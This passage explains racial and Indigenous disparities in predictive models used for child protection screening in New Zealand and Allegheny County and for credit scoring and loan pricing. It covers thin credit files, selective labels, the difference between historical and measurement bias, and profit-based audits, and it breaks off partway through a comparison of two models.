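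The Ministry of Social Development's *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014) describes models that predicted whether officials would confirm maltreatment by age two. The Ministry tested them on children born in 2007 and looked at the 3,114 with the highest scores, about 5% of the total. By age five, officials had confirmed maltreatment for 31% of this group. The group included about a third of all children with a confirmed finding by that age.

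The Ministry left ethnicity out of the model because it added little accuracy. Even so, Māori children made up 69% of the 3,000 highest scores, compared with 61% of children with confirmed maltreatment by age two. At 61%, the high-scoring group would have included about 240 fewer Māori children.

The Ministry had asked Joanne Baxter of the University of Otago to review an interim version of the report from a Māori perspective. Baxter (2013), in *External Peer Review*, concluded that the model would misclassify Māori children disproportionately and that there was too little evidence to support using it with them. She also noted that the interim report gave no false positive figures for Māori. The final report partly addressed her concerns, finding that a flag was more likely to be right for Māori children than for children overall and that the model identified a larger share of known Māori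 cases. Māori children could still be over-represented among those flagged, because identifying more of the cases in one group puts more of its children on the list, including more whose parents have done nothing wrong.

As a remedy, the Ministry tested separate models for Māori and other children. It took the highest scores from each in proportion to the group's share of known maltreatment, with no notable loss of accuracy. Baxter's review found that the main predictors differed between Māori and other children, which is another reason to consider separate models. But the remedy relies on the 61% Māori share of known maltreatment being correct. The Ministry acknowledged that much abuse goes undetected, and it was still studying whether bias affected which families came to the attention of child protection services. If officials notice or confirm maltreatment more readily in Māori families,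 a list that is 61% Māori still over-represents them.

A separate ethical review, *Ethical Issues for Māori in Predictive Risk Modelling* (Blank, Cram and colleagues, 2013), warned of "hyper-vigilance" after a referral. Flagged families would see more social workers, who would have more chances to find maltreatment. This would protect some children and expose other families to false accusations or wrongful removals. Both effects would fall mostly on Māori, many of whom already associate child welfare agencies with generations of child removal.

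The reviewers, who included Vaithianathan, also saw a possible benefit, because a list with many Māori children could direct more resources to them, provided services had something useful to offer. About 2,000 Māori newborns a year would count as high-risk, enough to occupy the entire Māori workforce in preventive services and leave nobody for other Māori families. Poverty affected 34% of Māori children and 16% of European children, and the reviewers worried that services would treat its effects as failings of the parents. They recommended wide consultation and Māori governance of the tool, which is related to Indigenous control of data.

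The Ministry next proposed to score all 60,000 children born in 2015 and follow them for two years to see whether the predictions came true. Anne Tolley, the Minister of Social Development, refused. A briefing had warned her that information about a child at very high risk might sit in the system without anyone acting on it, according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015). Vaithianathan also opposed watching without intervening, but she wanted the government to use the tool and study its effects closely. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician who reviewed the proposal for the Ministry, said the whole project should stop, as McLean reported in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*.

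Tolley's refusal ended the study of newborns but not all work on the model. The Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* says staff would continue working with anonymised historical cases to see whether a score could help them assess children who had already been reported. The Ministry expected to finish this work in early 2016.

### Screening calls in Allegheny County

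Vaithianathan also led the team that built the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced it in August 2016. About 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, but half of the reports to its child protection office involve a Black child.

State law requires an investigation when someone reports abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, a call screener decides whether to investigate. The tool gives the screener a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years. It uses child protection, court, jail and birth records, but not race. A score above 17 generally makes investigation the default if the family has a child aged 16 or under, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate. The investigators do not see the score.

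The label is therefore close to the one in the Latin American system. But Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm, which is a different outcome.

The developers mainly argue that people judge inconsistently without a score. Before 2016, screeners could look up the same records, but they had little guidance on how to weigh them and almost never learned what happened to the children afterwards. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared 29 screeners before and after the tool was introduced. Several had investigated Black families far more often than white families before they had the tool, and the racial gap varied much less from screener to screener once they did.

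Critics point out that following the score alone would produce a larger racial gap than the screeners' decisions do. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) simulated the county investigating every child the tool rated high-risk. The table shows the share of reported children selected for investigation, based on corrected data from the county.

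| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The screeners overrode enough scores to remove most of the gap the tool alone would have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong, another sign that they used their own judgement.

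It is less clear whether screeners using the score made more accurate decisions than the score alone. In the original data the score alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate, but in the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never intended the score to work alone, so screeners using it should be compared with screeners before 2016. They analysed 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 and found that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9. In the table above, the gap fell by 0.7 points. The two teams studied different periods, and Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports instead of individual children. In their yearly figures, the overall gap shrank sharply when the tool was introduced, then grew again. The reduction lasted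 among the highest-risk reports, where investigation is usually the default.

The gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half, although this estimate barely meets a lenient standard of statistical significance. Screeners also closed fewer reports about children who entered foster care within the next six months, with the rate falling from 1.50% to 1.17% for white families and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black families. Because foster care is used here as evidence of maltreatment, these figures would also reflect any racial bias in decisions to remove children.

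Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool. A field experiment in a different place independently supports their argument. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave child protection workers access to a risk score at random. Access reduced the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. Random assignment provides stronger evidence than a comparison of years, but only 4% of the children in that system were Black, and the estimates are imprecise.

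The Allegheny studies by Rittenhouse and colleagues and by Stapleton and colleagues compared only Black and white children, so their findings may not hold for Indigenous children. Rittenhouse and colleagues left out reports with no Black or white child, about 6% of the total.

Families and their lawyers cannot see the scores, according to an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. Allegheny County disputes parts of that investigation, and an ethical review it commissioned found the tool appropriate. One of the two reviewers, Tim Dare, had also reviewed New Zealand's model. In October 2026, the county still said it was using the tool. Oregon stopped using a similar algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, both partly because of concerns about race.

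### Selection for help and selection for investigation

Allegheny County also worked with researchers on a model that predicts which tenants facing eviction will become homeless, so that staff can offer them rental assistance before they ask. The model, which Baumann describes in his dissertation, identified a higher share of at-risk Black residents than of at-risk white residents, so its errors favoured the minority group.

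The same pattern would mean something different in child protection. Suppose a model scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, and the outcome it is meant to predict will happen to 100 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, has the outcome | 80 | 60 |
| Flagged, does not have the outcome | 200 | 100 |
| Not flagged, has the outcome | 20 | 40 |

If a flag brings an offer of rent money, group A does better. The model misses 20 people in group A who need help, against 40 in group B, and group A's 200 unnecessary offers cost the county money but do little harm to the recipients. If a flag brings an investigation, 200 families in group A face questions about their parenting without cause, twice as many as in group B. An auditor should therefore focus mainly on missed cases when a model distributes help. False positives matter much more when it selects people for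 investigation, although missing a child in danger may be the worst error.

The distinction between investigation and support is not always clear. An investigation can lead to useful services, and an offer of support can turn into the monitoring that the Māori reviewers feared. A tenant can usually turn down rent money without consequences, but a parent may not feel free to refuse a visit from a child protection worker.

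Finding people at risk also does not ensure that they get help. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) evaluates another Allegheny tool, which ranks people seeking housing support. The tool replaced a questionnaire that critics considered racially biased, and its scores were similar across racial groups. But the researchers found that the racial gap in who received services did not narrow correspondingly. They attribute this partly to eligibility factors such as chronic homelessness and military service, and partly to a survey-based score that staff use instead when the county's data on a person are poor.

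## Credit scores built on thin files

Missing records usually count against a loan applicant, whereas in child protection they can make a child look safe. US lenders rely on credit scores, which use a person's borrowing history to predict whether they will fall behind on payments. A short history, or "thin file", gives the model little data, so the score predicts repayment poorly.

Minority mortgage applicants are more likely than others to have thin files. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) estimated that the gap in mortgage approvals would shrink by about half if scores were as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else. Scores can be imprecise for a group without being too high or too low on average.

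### What a credit file holds

Credit bureaus build files from reports by lenders and debt collectors. A file lists a person's loans and cards, balances, credit limits, late payments, unpaid bills that went to collectors, bankruptcies and recent applications for credit. Scores depend mainly on the number of accounts, the length of the history, past defaults, the share of available credit used, and the mix of account types. Scores do not use race or income.

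If a bank refuses a family's applications for years, the next bank has no evidence that they repay their debts, and may refuse them too. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis". Parents can also help their children build a credit history by adding them to an established card account. *Racial and ethnic disparities in credit scores and length of credit history* (2025) found large racial gaps in the length of credit histories, and found that Black consumers were less likely to use joint accounts or become authorised users of someone else's card. Immigrants usually start with an empty file, because US bureaus do not see foreign credit histories.

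Fewer US adults lack a credit record than officials once thought. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, estimate that 2.7% of US adults had no credit record in 2020 and another 9.8% had one too old or too sparse to score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau originally estimated that 11% of adults had no record in 2010, but the corrected figure is 5.8%. The original data left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, closed accounts or debts in collection. The update does not break the figures down by race.

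The main racial difference in US credit files is in what they contain, since almost everyone has one. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. They found that 94% of Black Americans had a credit file by age 30, compared with 91% of all Americans. Black 30-year-olds had an average of 10 accounts and white 30-year-olds had 11. Blattner and Nelson found a larger difference among mortgage applicants, where minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. The two studies cover different populations, and groups with similar averages can still differ in how many people have very few accounts.

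### How noise excludes good borrowers

Suppose a lender rates applicants' ability to repay from 0 to 100 and approves anyone it estimates at 70 or above. The average applicant is at 60. Carla and Dana both have files that point to a rating of 75, but Carla's covers 15 years and Dana's covers two. A careful lender gives less weight to Dana's file and more to the average:

estimate = group mean + reliability × (signal − group mean)

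The signal is the rating an applicant's file suggests. Reliability is the share of the variance in signals that comes from real differences between people rather than noise. If V is the variance of people's true ratings and N is the variance of the noise, reliability is V/(V + N). Here the group is all applicants, so the lender does not need to know anyone's race.

If Carla's file has a reliability of 0.8, her estimate is 60 + 0.8 × 15 = 72, and she gets the loan. If Dana's file has a reliability of 0.5, her estimate is 60 + 0.5 × 15 = 67.5, and she does not. Dana would need a signal of 80 to reach the cutoff, while Carla needs only 72.5.

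The effect on a whole group can be large. Suppose true ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 among both people with thick files and people with thin files, and 16% of each group really are above 70. The lender would approve about 13% of people with thick files and 8% of people with thin files.

Noise can also help applicants. If the cutoff were 50, the lender would estimate an applicant with a signal of 45 at 48 with a thick file and 52.5 with a thin one, and so would approve the loan only if the file were thin. Noise mostly excludes people when lenders approve only applicants they judge better than average, as in the earlier example.

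Stanford HAI's *How flawed data aggravates inequality in credit* explains that one late payment many years ago can do outsized damage to the score of someone with a thin file. Laura Blattner points out that such an old default may reveal little about the future.

### Refused applicants and missing outcomes

A lender that wants to check its scores faces the problem of selective labels, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

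Suppose 500 people with thin files apply for a bank loan. Loan officers approve 100 of them, mostly people with a good reference from a landlord, and 5 of the 100 default. The bank doesn't record the references. A model fitted only to these loans would estimate a 5% default risk for people with thin files.

Reject inference means estimating the missing outcomes. The simplest version assumes that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as approved applicants with the same recorded features, which gives 20 defaults among the 400 people refused. But if the references had picked out the safer applicants, the true number might be 60, or 15%. The estimate of 20 could also be too high. If the officers had refused people out of prejudice, some of those people might have been safer than the borrowers they approved.

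The bank could avoid guessing by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it chose 40 and 6 defaulted, it would estimate a 15% risk for the whole refused group without assuming anything about why the officers refused them. The margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, and a random sample of 400 from a larger pool would reduce it to about 3.5.

The experiment also costs money. If the lender loses $1,000 on each default and earns $100 on each repaid loan, it loses $2,600 on the 40 loans. The 6 people who default have worse credit files than before, while the other 34 gain a record of repayment.

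Blattner and Nelson could not run such an experiment, so they used two substitutes. The first was how mortgage applicants handled their other debts. About 91% of refused applicants had some other form of credit. They counted an applicant who fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying as a defaulter.

Using defaults on other debts as a proxy for mortgage default assumes that people who default on one would also default on the other, which is only partly true. Among approved applicants who defaulted on other debts, 42% also fell behind on their mortgage. Only 35% of those who fell behind on a mortgage had defaulted on other debts. If the link between the two kinds of default is weaker for one group, the comparison between groups will be inaccurate.

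The second substitute is closer to random lending. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, US regulators periodically examine whether banks serve low- and moderate-income areas, and banks lend more in those areas shortly before an examination. If a bank makes 10 extra loans in that period and records 3 extra defaults, the default rate among people it would otherwise have narrowly refused is 30%. The actual rate for minority borrowers at the margin was 6.9%, compared with an average of 5.5% among all approved minority borrowers. For other borrowers, the rates were 6.3% at the margin and 4.2% on average. This method cannot measure default rates among applicants who were far from approval.

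### Testing the model and the file

Blattner and Nelson matched TransUnion credit records for 50 million people, covering 2009 to 2017, to property and marketing records. They estimated each person's race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses surname and address, and combined all racial and ethnic minorities into one category. A widely used commercial score, VantageScore 3.0, had an AUC of 0.805 for minority mortgage applicants and 0.863 for others.

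The problem could lie in the model, if the same features mean different things in different groups or the training data contain too few minority borrowers. Fitting a separate model for each group, or weighting the two groups equally, should then narrow the gap. If the problem lies in the credit files, neither change should narrow it much.

To find out, the researchers fitted their own models to the records of 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 features. The table gives the AUC for the commercial score in this sample and for three versions of XGBoost, a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees.

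| | Minority applicants | Other applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial score | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.055 |
| One model for everyone | 0.840 | 0.887 | 0.047 |
| Separate model for each group | 0.839 | 0.887 | 0.048 |
| One model, groups weighted equally | 0.840 | 0.886 | 0.046 |

Training separate models for each group and weighting the groups equally left the gap almost unchanged. Blattner and Nelson conclude that the same features predict default in much the same way for both groups. XGBoost might instead have already been predicting race from the other features and adjusting for it, but a much simpler logistic regression, which was worse at predicting race, gave the same result.

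They also say that more advanced prediction technology cannot fix the problem. It cannot close the gap, but the new model was more accurate for minority applicants than the commercial score was for everyone else. A lender could therefore use a better model to make its scores more reliable for people with thin files, even if other applicants gained nearly as much.

The commercial score was less accurate for people with few accounts or a past default. Its AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. The researchers sorted files into nine types by thickness, past default and whether they included a mortgage. Minority applicants more often had the types of file on which the score was less accurate, and this accounted for 46% of the gap in accuracy. The figure for low-income applicants was 53%.

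By the researchers' definition, 43% of minority applicants and 30% of others had thin files. Most of the difference came from thin files with a serious default, which 24% of minority applicants and 11% of others had. Thin files with no history of default were about equally common in the two groups, at 14% and 15%.

The other half of the gap is harder to explain. It was concentrated among people with no past default. In this group, the score predicted default less accurately for minority borrowers than for other borrowers with the same type of file. Lenders may report first defaults less consistently for minority borrowers. Minority borrowers may also have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to predict from any file. If unstable incomes are the main reason, better records could close only part of the gap.

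### What equal precision would change

To estimate the effect on lending, Blattner and Nelson modelled a lender that sees a credit score and a second signal. The second signal stands for everything else the lender knows, such as the applicant's home equity and existing debts. The lender weighs each signal by its precision, as in the example of Carla and Dana. They estimate that the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

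In a simulation where scores were equally precise for minority and other applicants, the minority approval rate rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, while the rate for others stayed at 54.5%. The gap fell from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points. Nearly half of the increase came from fewer refusals of people whose true risk was low enough for a loan. Mistaken approvals also fell, which would save lenders money.

Low-income applicants gained much less. Their approval rate rose by only 0.8 points, from 35.7% to 36.5%, because more precise scores also identified risky applicants whom lenders had been approving. The study's abstract reports that disparities for disadvantaged groups fell by about half, but the gap in approval rates fell by that much only for minority applicants.

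The simulation keeps each group's true risk fixed and assumes that competition leaves lenders with no excess profit. It also assumes that precision improves, but lenders would have to find new information to achieve this, and the result would depend on what that information revealed.

### Who gains from added data

Lenders can add records of rent, phone and utility payments to a thin file, or look at the applicant's bank transactions. *AI-BAAM* (2025) proposes using bank statements to score small Malaysian firms with little credit history, because the statements show how regular a firm's income is, how it spends money and how stable its cash flow is. The approach works only if the new records predict repayment and people with thin files have them. A tenant who pays rent in cash, for example, may have no record of those payments.

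More data helps people whose records are better than the lender assumed. If bank statements raise the reliability of Dana's file from 0.5 to 0.8, her estimate rises from 67.5 to 72 and she gets the loan. But the estimate for an applicant with a signal of 50 would fall from 55 to 52, and that applicant could lose a loan from a lender whose cutoff is between those two numbers.

When Blattner and Nelson added data on payday loans, which traditional credit bureaus often lack, the racial gap in credit score accuracy did not shrink. Bakker and colleagues found that missed payments early in adulthood are the main source of racial gaps in credit scores. By age 30, 73% of Black Americans and 36% of white Americans had been at least 90 days late on a payment within the past four years. The trouble typically starts with a small phone or utility bill that goes to a collector, as the Minneapolis Fed's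 *Why do some people pay loans on time?* also reports.

Unpaid phone and utility bills already lower many people's scores. Adding a full history of these bills would help people who pay on time, but it could also add more late payments to the file. Bakker and colleagues cite a study of mortgage applications by Fuster and colleagues, which found that more account information would widen the gap between Black and white borrowers' scores. They also found that current scores understate the average risk of Black borrowers, so fuller data could lower some of their scores.

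Approvals can rise even when the gap in average scores widens. More precise scores are more spread out, which can move some people above the cutoff and others further below it. A lender testing new data should therefore count how many people in each group gain or lose a loan, and how many of those newly approved repay.

Blattner and Nelson's model suggests that the extra information lenders use helps them identify good minority borrowers. When the researchers removed everything except the credit score, the rate of mistaken refusals rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 3.2% to 3.9% for others. The minority approval rate stayed at 37.4%, so the extra information had mainly changed which minority applicants got loans.

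New data may be more useful where credit bureaus cover few people, as in much of sub-Saharan Africa. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes research on M-Shwari, a Kenyan service that lends through mobile phones. About 34% of eligible people took a loan. Access made them about 6 percentage points less likely to go without essential spending after a loss of income, and the loans added to their other borrowing instead of replacing it. These results are evidence that borrowers benefited, but the research does not compare ethnic groups.

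### Native American reservations

Bakker and colleagues report an average credit score of 641 for American Indians and Alaska Natives in 2020, compared with 719 for white Americans. They cite Brown, Cookson and Heimer, who found that people exposed to financial institutions as children on Native American reservations were less likely to miss payments as adults. A lack of banks may therefore make people more likely to miss payments later, as well as shortening their credit files, and to that extent the lower scores reflect historical bias.

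Land ownership may also limit what credit files contain. The federal government holds much reservation land in trust, which makes it harder for a bank to take a home there as security for a mortgage. In Blattner and Nelson's data, scores were more accurate for people whose files included a mortgage. Fewer mortgages on reservations could make residents' scores less accurate, but Blattner and Nelson do not test this, because they combine Native Americans with all other minorities.

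No comparable study appears to have measured how precisely credit scores predict repayment for Indigenous borrowers in Canada, Australia or New Zealand. The American estimates may not apply there because banks and credit bureaus in those countries follow different rules. A lender could start by comparing AUC and calibration between Indigenous and other borrowers, using self-reported Indigenous status and enough defaults in each group for a meaningful result.

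### One correction, two kinds of bias

Real lending data seldom show whether a group's poor repayment record is accurate. Baumann and researchers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo therefore wrote a program that creates artificial people with known biases in their data. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) describes a loan version in which each applicant has a salary, a city zone and a true ability to repay. Historical bias lowers one group's real salary, the quality of its neighbourhoods or its ability to repay. Measurement bias distorts what the lender records without changing the true values.

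Baumann and his co-authors found that adjusting a model's scores after fitting could correct several kinds of bias, but not measurement bias in the label. To see why, suppose a bank has records of 100 people in group B, and 60 appear to have repaid and 40 to have defaulted. The bank already approves 90% of repayers in group A, so it sets a separate cutoff that approves 90% of the recorded repayers in group B. This cutoff also approves 30% of the recorded defaulters.

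The records are accurate under historical bias, but some are wrong under measurement bias. Suppose 20 of the 40 recorded defaulters actually repaid, and the bank approves those 20 at the same 30% rate as the other recorded defaulters.

| Group B | Historical bias | Measurement bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded repayers | 60 | 60 |
| True repayers | 60 | 80 |
| True repayers approved | 54 | 60 |
| Share of true repayers approved | 90% | 75% |

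The correction works in the first case and falls short in the second, although an audit based on the bank's records would show 90% both times. If the bank instead approved 80 people from group B to match the number in group A, all 80 might repay under measurement bias, but at least 20 would default under historical bias. Equal approval rates also reduced accuracy more than other fairness standards did in many of Baumann's experiments.

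*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) points out that historical and measurement bias in the label are mathematically equivalent in this simulation and differ only in the causes they represent. A bank would therefore need outside evidence, such as a check of borrowers' own payment receipts, to choose the right correction.

The experiments also showed that hiding group membership from a model can make its decisions less fair when the features are mismeasured. If a bank records salaries 10% too low for one group, a model given group membership can correct for the error. Random noise and missing payment records don't produce a fixed error to correct, which may be why separate models helped minority applicants so little in Blattner and Nelson's data.

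## A race-blind lending model audited by profit

Hiding race from a lending model can also produce errors in a minority group's favour. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online lending platform made in 2019. The platform's software approved and priced the loans without human involvement and without using race or sex. Loans to Black borrowers earned less than loans to white, Hispanic or Asian borrowers, most likely because the model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and the platform therefore charged them too little for that risk.

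The platform gave the researchers every feature in its risk model, the terms of each loan and the monthly repayments, but withheld the risk scores. US law prohibits lenders from asking about race on most loans other than mortgages, so the platform estimated race with BISG. It estimated sex from first names. The researchers counted each loan towards each group in proportion to the estimated probability that the borrower belonged to that group.

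### Why approval and default rates can mislead

Auditors of lending algorithms most often divide one group's approval rate by another's. Some instead compare default rates among borrowers, reasoning that a lender must have been more lenient towards a group that defaults more. Both methods can suggest bias where there is none.

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's true risk of default and approves everyone with a risk of 10% or less.

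| True risk of default | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 300 | Approve |
| 10% | 200 | 300 | Approve |
| 20% | 200 | 400 | Refuse |

The lender applies one accurate rule to everyone. It approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, which looks like discrimination against group B. But 6% of group B's borrowers default (36 of 600), compared with 4% of group A's (32 of 800), which looks like leniency towards group B.

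A lender's standard shows in how it treats applicants at the margin of approval, here those with a 10% risk of default. A group's default rate also includes borrowers well below that cutoff, and group A has more of them. Economists call this problem inframarginality. Blattner and Nelson avoided it by estimating default rates among mortgage borrowers who had only just qualified.

Coots and her co-authors compared profits instead, using a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If lenders compete for customers and judge risk accurately, they should charge each borrower just enough to earn the same expected return. Suppose the lender in the example makes one-year loans, recovers nothing after a default and wants to earn 8%. It must charge 10.2% interest to borrowers with a 2% risk of default and 20% to those with a 10% risk. Group B then pays a higher average rate than group A (15.1% against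 12.7%), but the lender earns 8% from both.

Returns differ when the lender misjudges one group. Suppose its model assigns a 10% default risk to some borrowers in each group, and the lender charges them all 20% interest to earn an 8% return. If the true risk is 12% for those in group B, the lender gets back 0.88 × $120 = $105.60 for every $100 it lends them, a return of 5.6%. It would have to charge them 22.7% to earn 8%.

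Auditors also commonly use regression to compare the interest rates of borrowers who have the same recorded risk factors. If the model is race-blind, an auditor who adjusts for every feature it uses will find no effect of race, because the model gives borrowers with the same features the same rate. The auditor can't tell from this result whether the rates match each group's true risk.

### Lower returns on loans to Black borrowers

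The researchers measured profit with the internal rate of return, the annual rate r that makes the discounted repayments equal to the amount lent:

amount lent = Σ repayment in month t / (1 + r)^(t/12)

They added up the cash flows for each group and calculated a single return. The table shows the results, with interest rates as annual percentage rates.

| Group | Average interest rate | Default rate | Annual return |
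|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Black borrowers paid higher interest rates on average than white borrowers. They paid about the same as Hispanic borrowers but defaulted more often, so comparing interest rates without default rates could suggest that the platform overcharged Black borrowers. Women paid almost the same rates as men and defaulted less, so loans to women were more profitable.

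The audit does not support any firm conclusion about Native American borrowers. The estimated probabilities that borrowers are Native American add up to only 356 loans, and the main comparison of returns leaves this group out.

### Testing the explanations

The platform openly set a higher target return on loans where it expected to lose a larger share, as a cautious lender may do. Black borrowers were riskier than others, and the platform's average target for them was among the highest of any group. This policy should therefore have made loans to Black borrowers slightly more profitable.

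Black borrowers might instead have shopped around more and accepted only good offers. To test this, the researchers used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate the returns if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested. They predicted each return from the interest rate, the loan amount and a risk score that took race and sex into account. The gaps remained, but the prediction formula was fitted to the 2019 borrowers, and many of the later applicants never took a loan. The acceptance rates also give little support to the shopping explanation for the racial gap, since 16.4% of approved Black applicants took the loan, compared with 13.4% of approved white applicants.

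That left errors in the risk estimates. The researchers fitted their own race-blind and sex-blind model to the platform's features and compared its predictions with actual defaults. The model was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but it significantly underestimated how often Black borrowers would default. It was well calibrated for men and slightly overestimated the risk for women.

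A reconstructed model could have faults that the platform's own model lacked, so the researchers also used interest rates as a proxy for the platform's missing scores. If the platform estimated risk correctly and charged higher rates for higher risk, borrowers paying the same rate should default equally often. But at any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. The platform's own model therefore probably made the same errors as the reconstructed one.

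Nobody has established why this gap exists. Two people with the same income and credit history may differ in whether relatives can lend them money after a job loss, and a credit file does not record that. Borrowers were also repaying these loans during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the pandemic hurt Black borrowers more than others with similar files, part of the gap could be specific to those years.

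### What adding race would change

The researchers then fitted a second model that used estimated race and sex as features. It was well calibrated for every group they tested. The table shows how they expected approvals and interest rates to change if the platform adopted such a model.

| Group | Approval rate | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | Down 3 points | Up 0.8 points |
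| White, Hispanic and Asian applicants | Up about 1 point | Little change |
| Women | Up 1.5 points | Little change |
| Men | Down 0.5 points | Up 0.3 points |

The average loan to a Black borrower is $8,668 over three years. On that loan, an extra 0.8 percentage points of interest adds about $3.55 to each monthly payment, or roughly $130 in total. Losing the loan could matter much more to the applicants the platform would newly refuse.

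A lender could not legally use this model, because setting prices by race or sex is disparate treatment. Coots and colleagues argue that the existing prices could also be unlawful under disparate-impact theory, since courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for unequal loan terms. A lender might avoid the conflict by finding new features that explain the difference in defaults, but it is unclear what those features would be.

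The profit test checks only the prices of loans the platform made, so it cannot rule out discrimination in refusals. If a lender refused half of its safest Black applicants at random and charged the others correctly, its returns would be equal across groups and the test would not detect the discrimination.

BISG also puts some loans in the wrong group, so the true gaps may be wider than the measured ones. And because BISG uses addresses, some of the apparent effect of race could be an effect of living in a poorer neighbourhood.

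### Studies that found minorities paying more

The platform is only one lender, but Bakker and colleagues found the same underestimate of Black borrowers' risk in credit scores nationally. The auditors also cite research in which business credit scores underestimated late payment by minority owners, and a study of subprime borrowers in which credit scores overestimated women's risk.

Evidence from mortgages points the other way. Robert Bartlett, one of the auditors, had earlier found with Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk (*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era*, 2022). Rouzer cites 2023 figures in which lenders refused mortgage applicants of colour more often than white applicants, whatever their credit score, income or loan size.

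If credit scores understate Black borrowers' risk, comparing people with the same score will exaggerate discrimination against them. That objection is strong for the figures on refusals but weaker for the mortgage rates, because the 2022 study used loans that government-backed bodies guaranteed or insured, so the lender bore little of the risk of default. A lender can also charge a group more for reasons unrelated to risk, such as its members having fewer banks nearby or comparing fewer offers. Both findings can therefore be correct, because a personal-loan model can charge Black borrowers too little by misjudging their risk while mortgage lenders overcharge them by exploiting a lack of competition.

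### Equal prices and unequal risk

The auditors count a price gap as discriminatory if differences in creditworthiness do not explain it. By that standard, the platform favoured Black borrowers and disadvantaged women. The standard tests whether people with the same risk pay the same price. It leaves open whether a group should have to pay for a higher risk that past injustice helped to cause.

Black borrowers' higher default rate may be an example of historical bias. If discrimination kept a family from building savings, the family has less to fall back on when someone loses a job, and the missed payments that follow are real. Accurate pricing then charges the descendants of people who suffered discrimination more to borrow. A race-aware model would also charge Black borrowers for their group's average default risk. About 87% of the platform's Black borrowers did not default, and they would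 have paid the higher rate too.

Underpricing also does harm. The lender loses money or recovers it from other customers, who may include women it already overcharges. Someone who gets a loan they cannot repay ends up with a worse credit file. One can therefore support accurate prices and still think that past discrimination calls for public help with savings, subsidised loans or another remedy that does not depend on a lender's mistakes.

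The answer also determines what an auditor should measure. If the goal is equal prices for equal risk, the auditor should test calibration and returns. If lenders should offset some of the inherited disadvantage, the auditor should measure how many people in each group get affordable loans, and a perfectly calibrated model could still fail that test.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

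Even a lender that accepts that default risk differs between groups can often choose between models. In the last step of a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff proposes a less discriminatory practice. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes how this step would apply to credit scoring. A refused applicant could produce a model that predicts default as accurately as the lender's but has a smaller gap in approval rates.

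Such models can exist because many combinations of features and weights fit the same records about equally well, which is called model multiplicity. The two models in the fintech audit had AUCs of 0.665 and 0.667, a difference within the margin of error, but one would have an approval rate for Black applicants 3 percentage points lower. A lender could not lawfully choose between those two, because one uses race. Two race-blind models can also differ, as in this invented example with 500 applicants in each group.

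| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: repayers approved | 310 | 290 |
| Group A: defaulters approved | 40 | 30 |
| Group B: repayers approved | 220 | 240 |
| Group B: defaulters approved | 30 | 40 |
| Approval rate, group A | 70% | 64% |
| Approval rate, group B | 50% | 56% |

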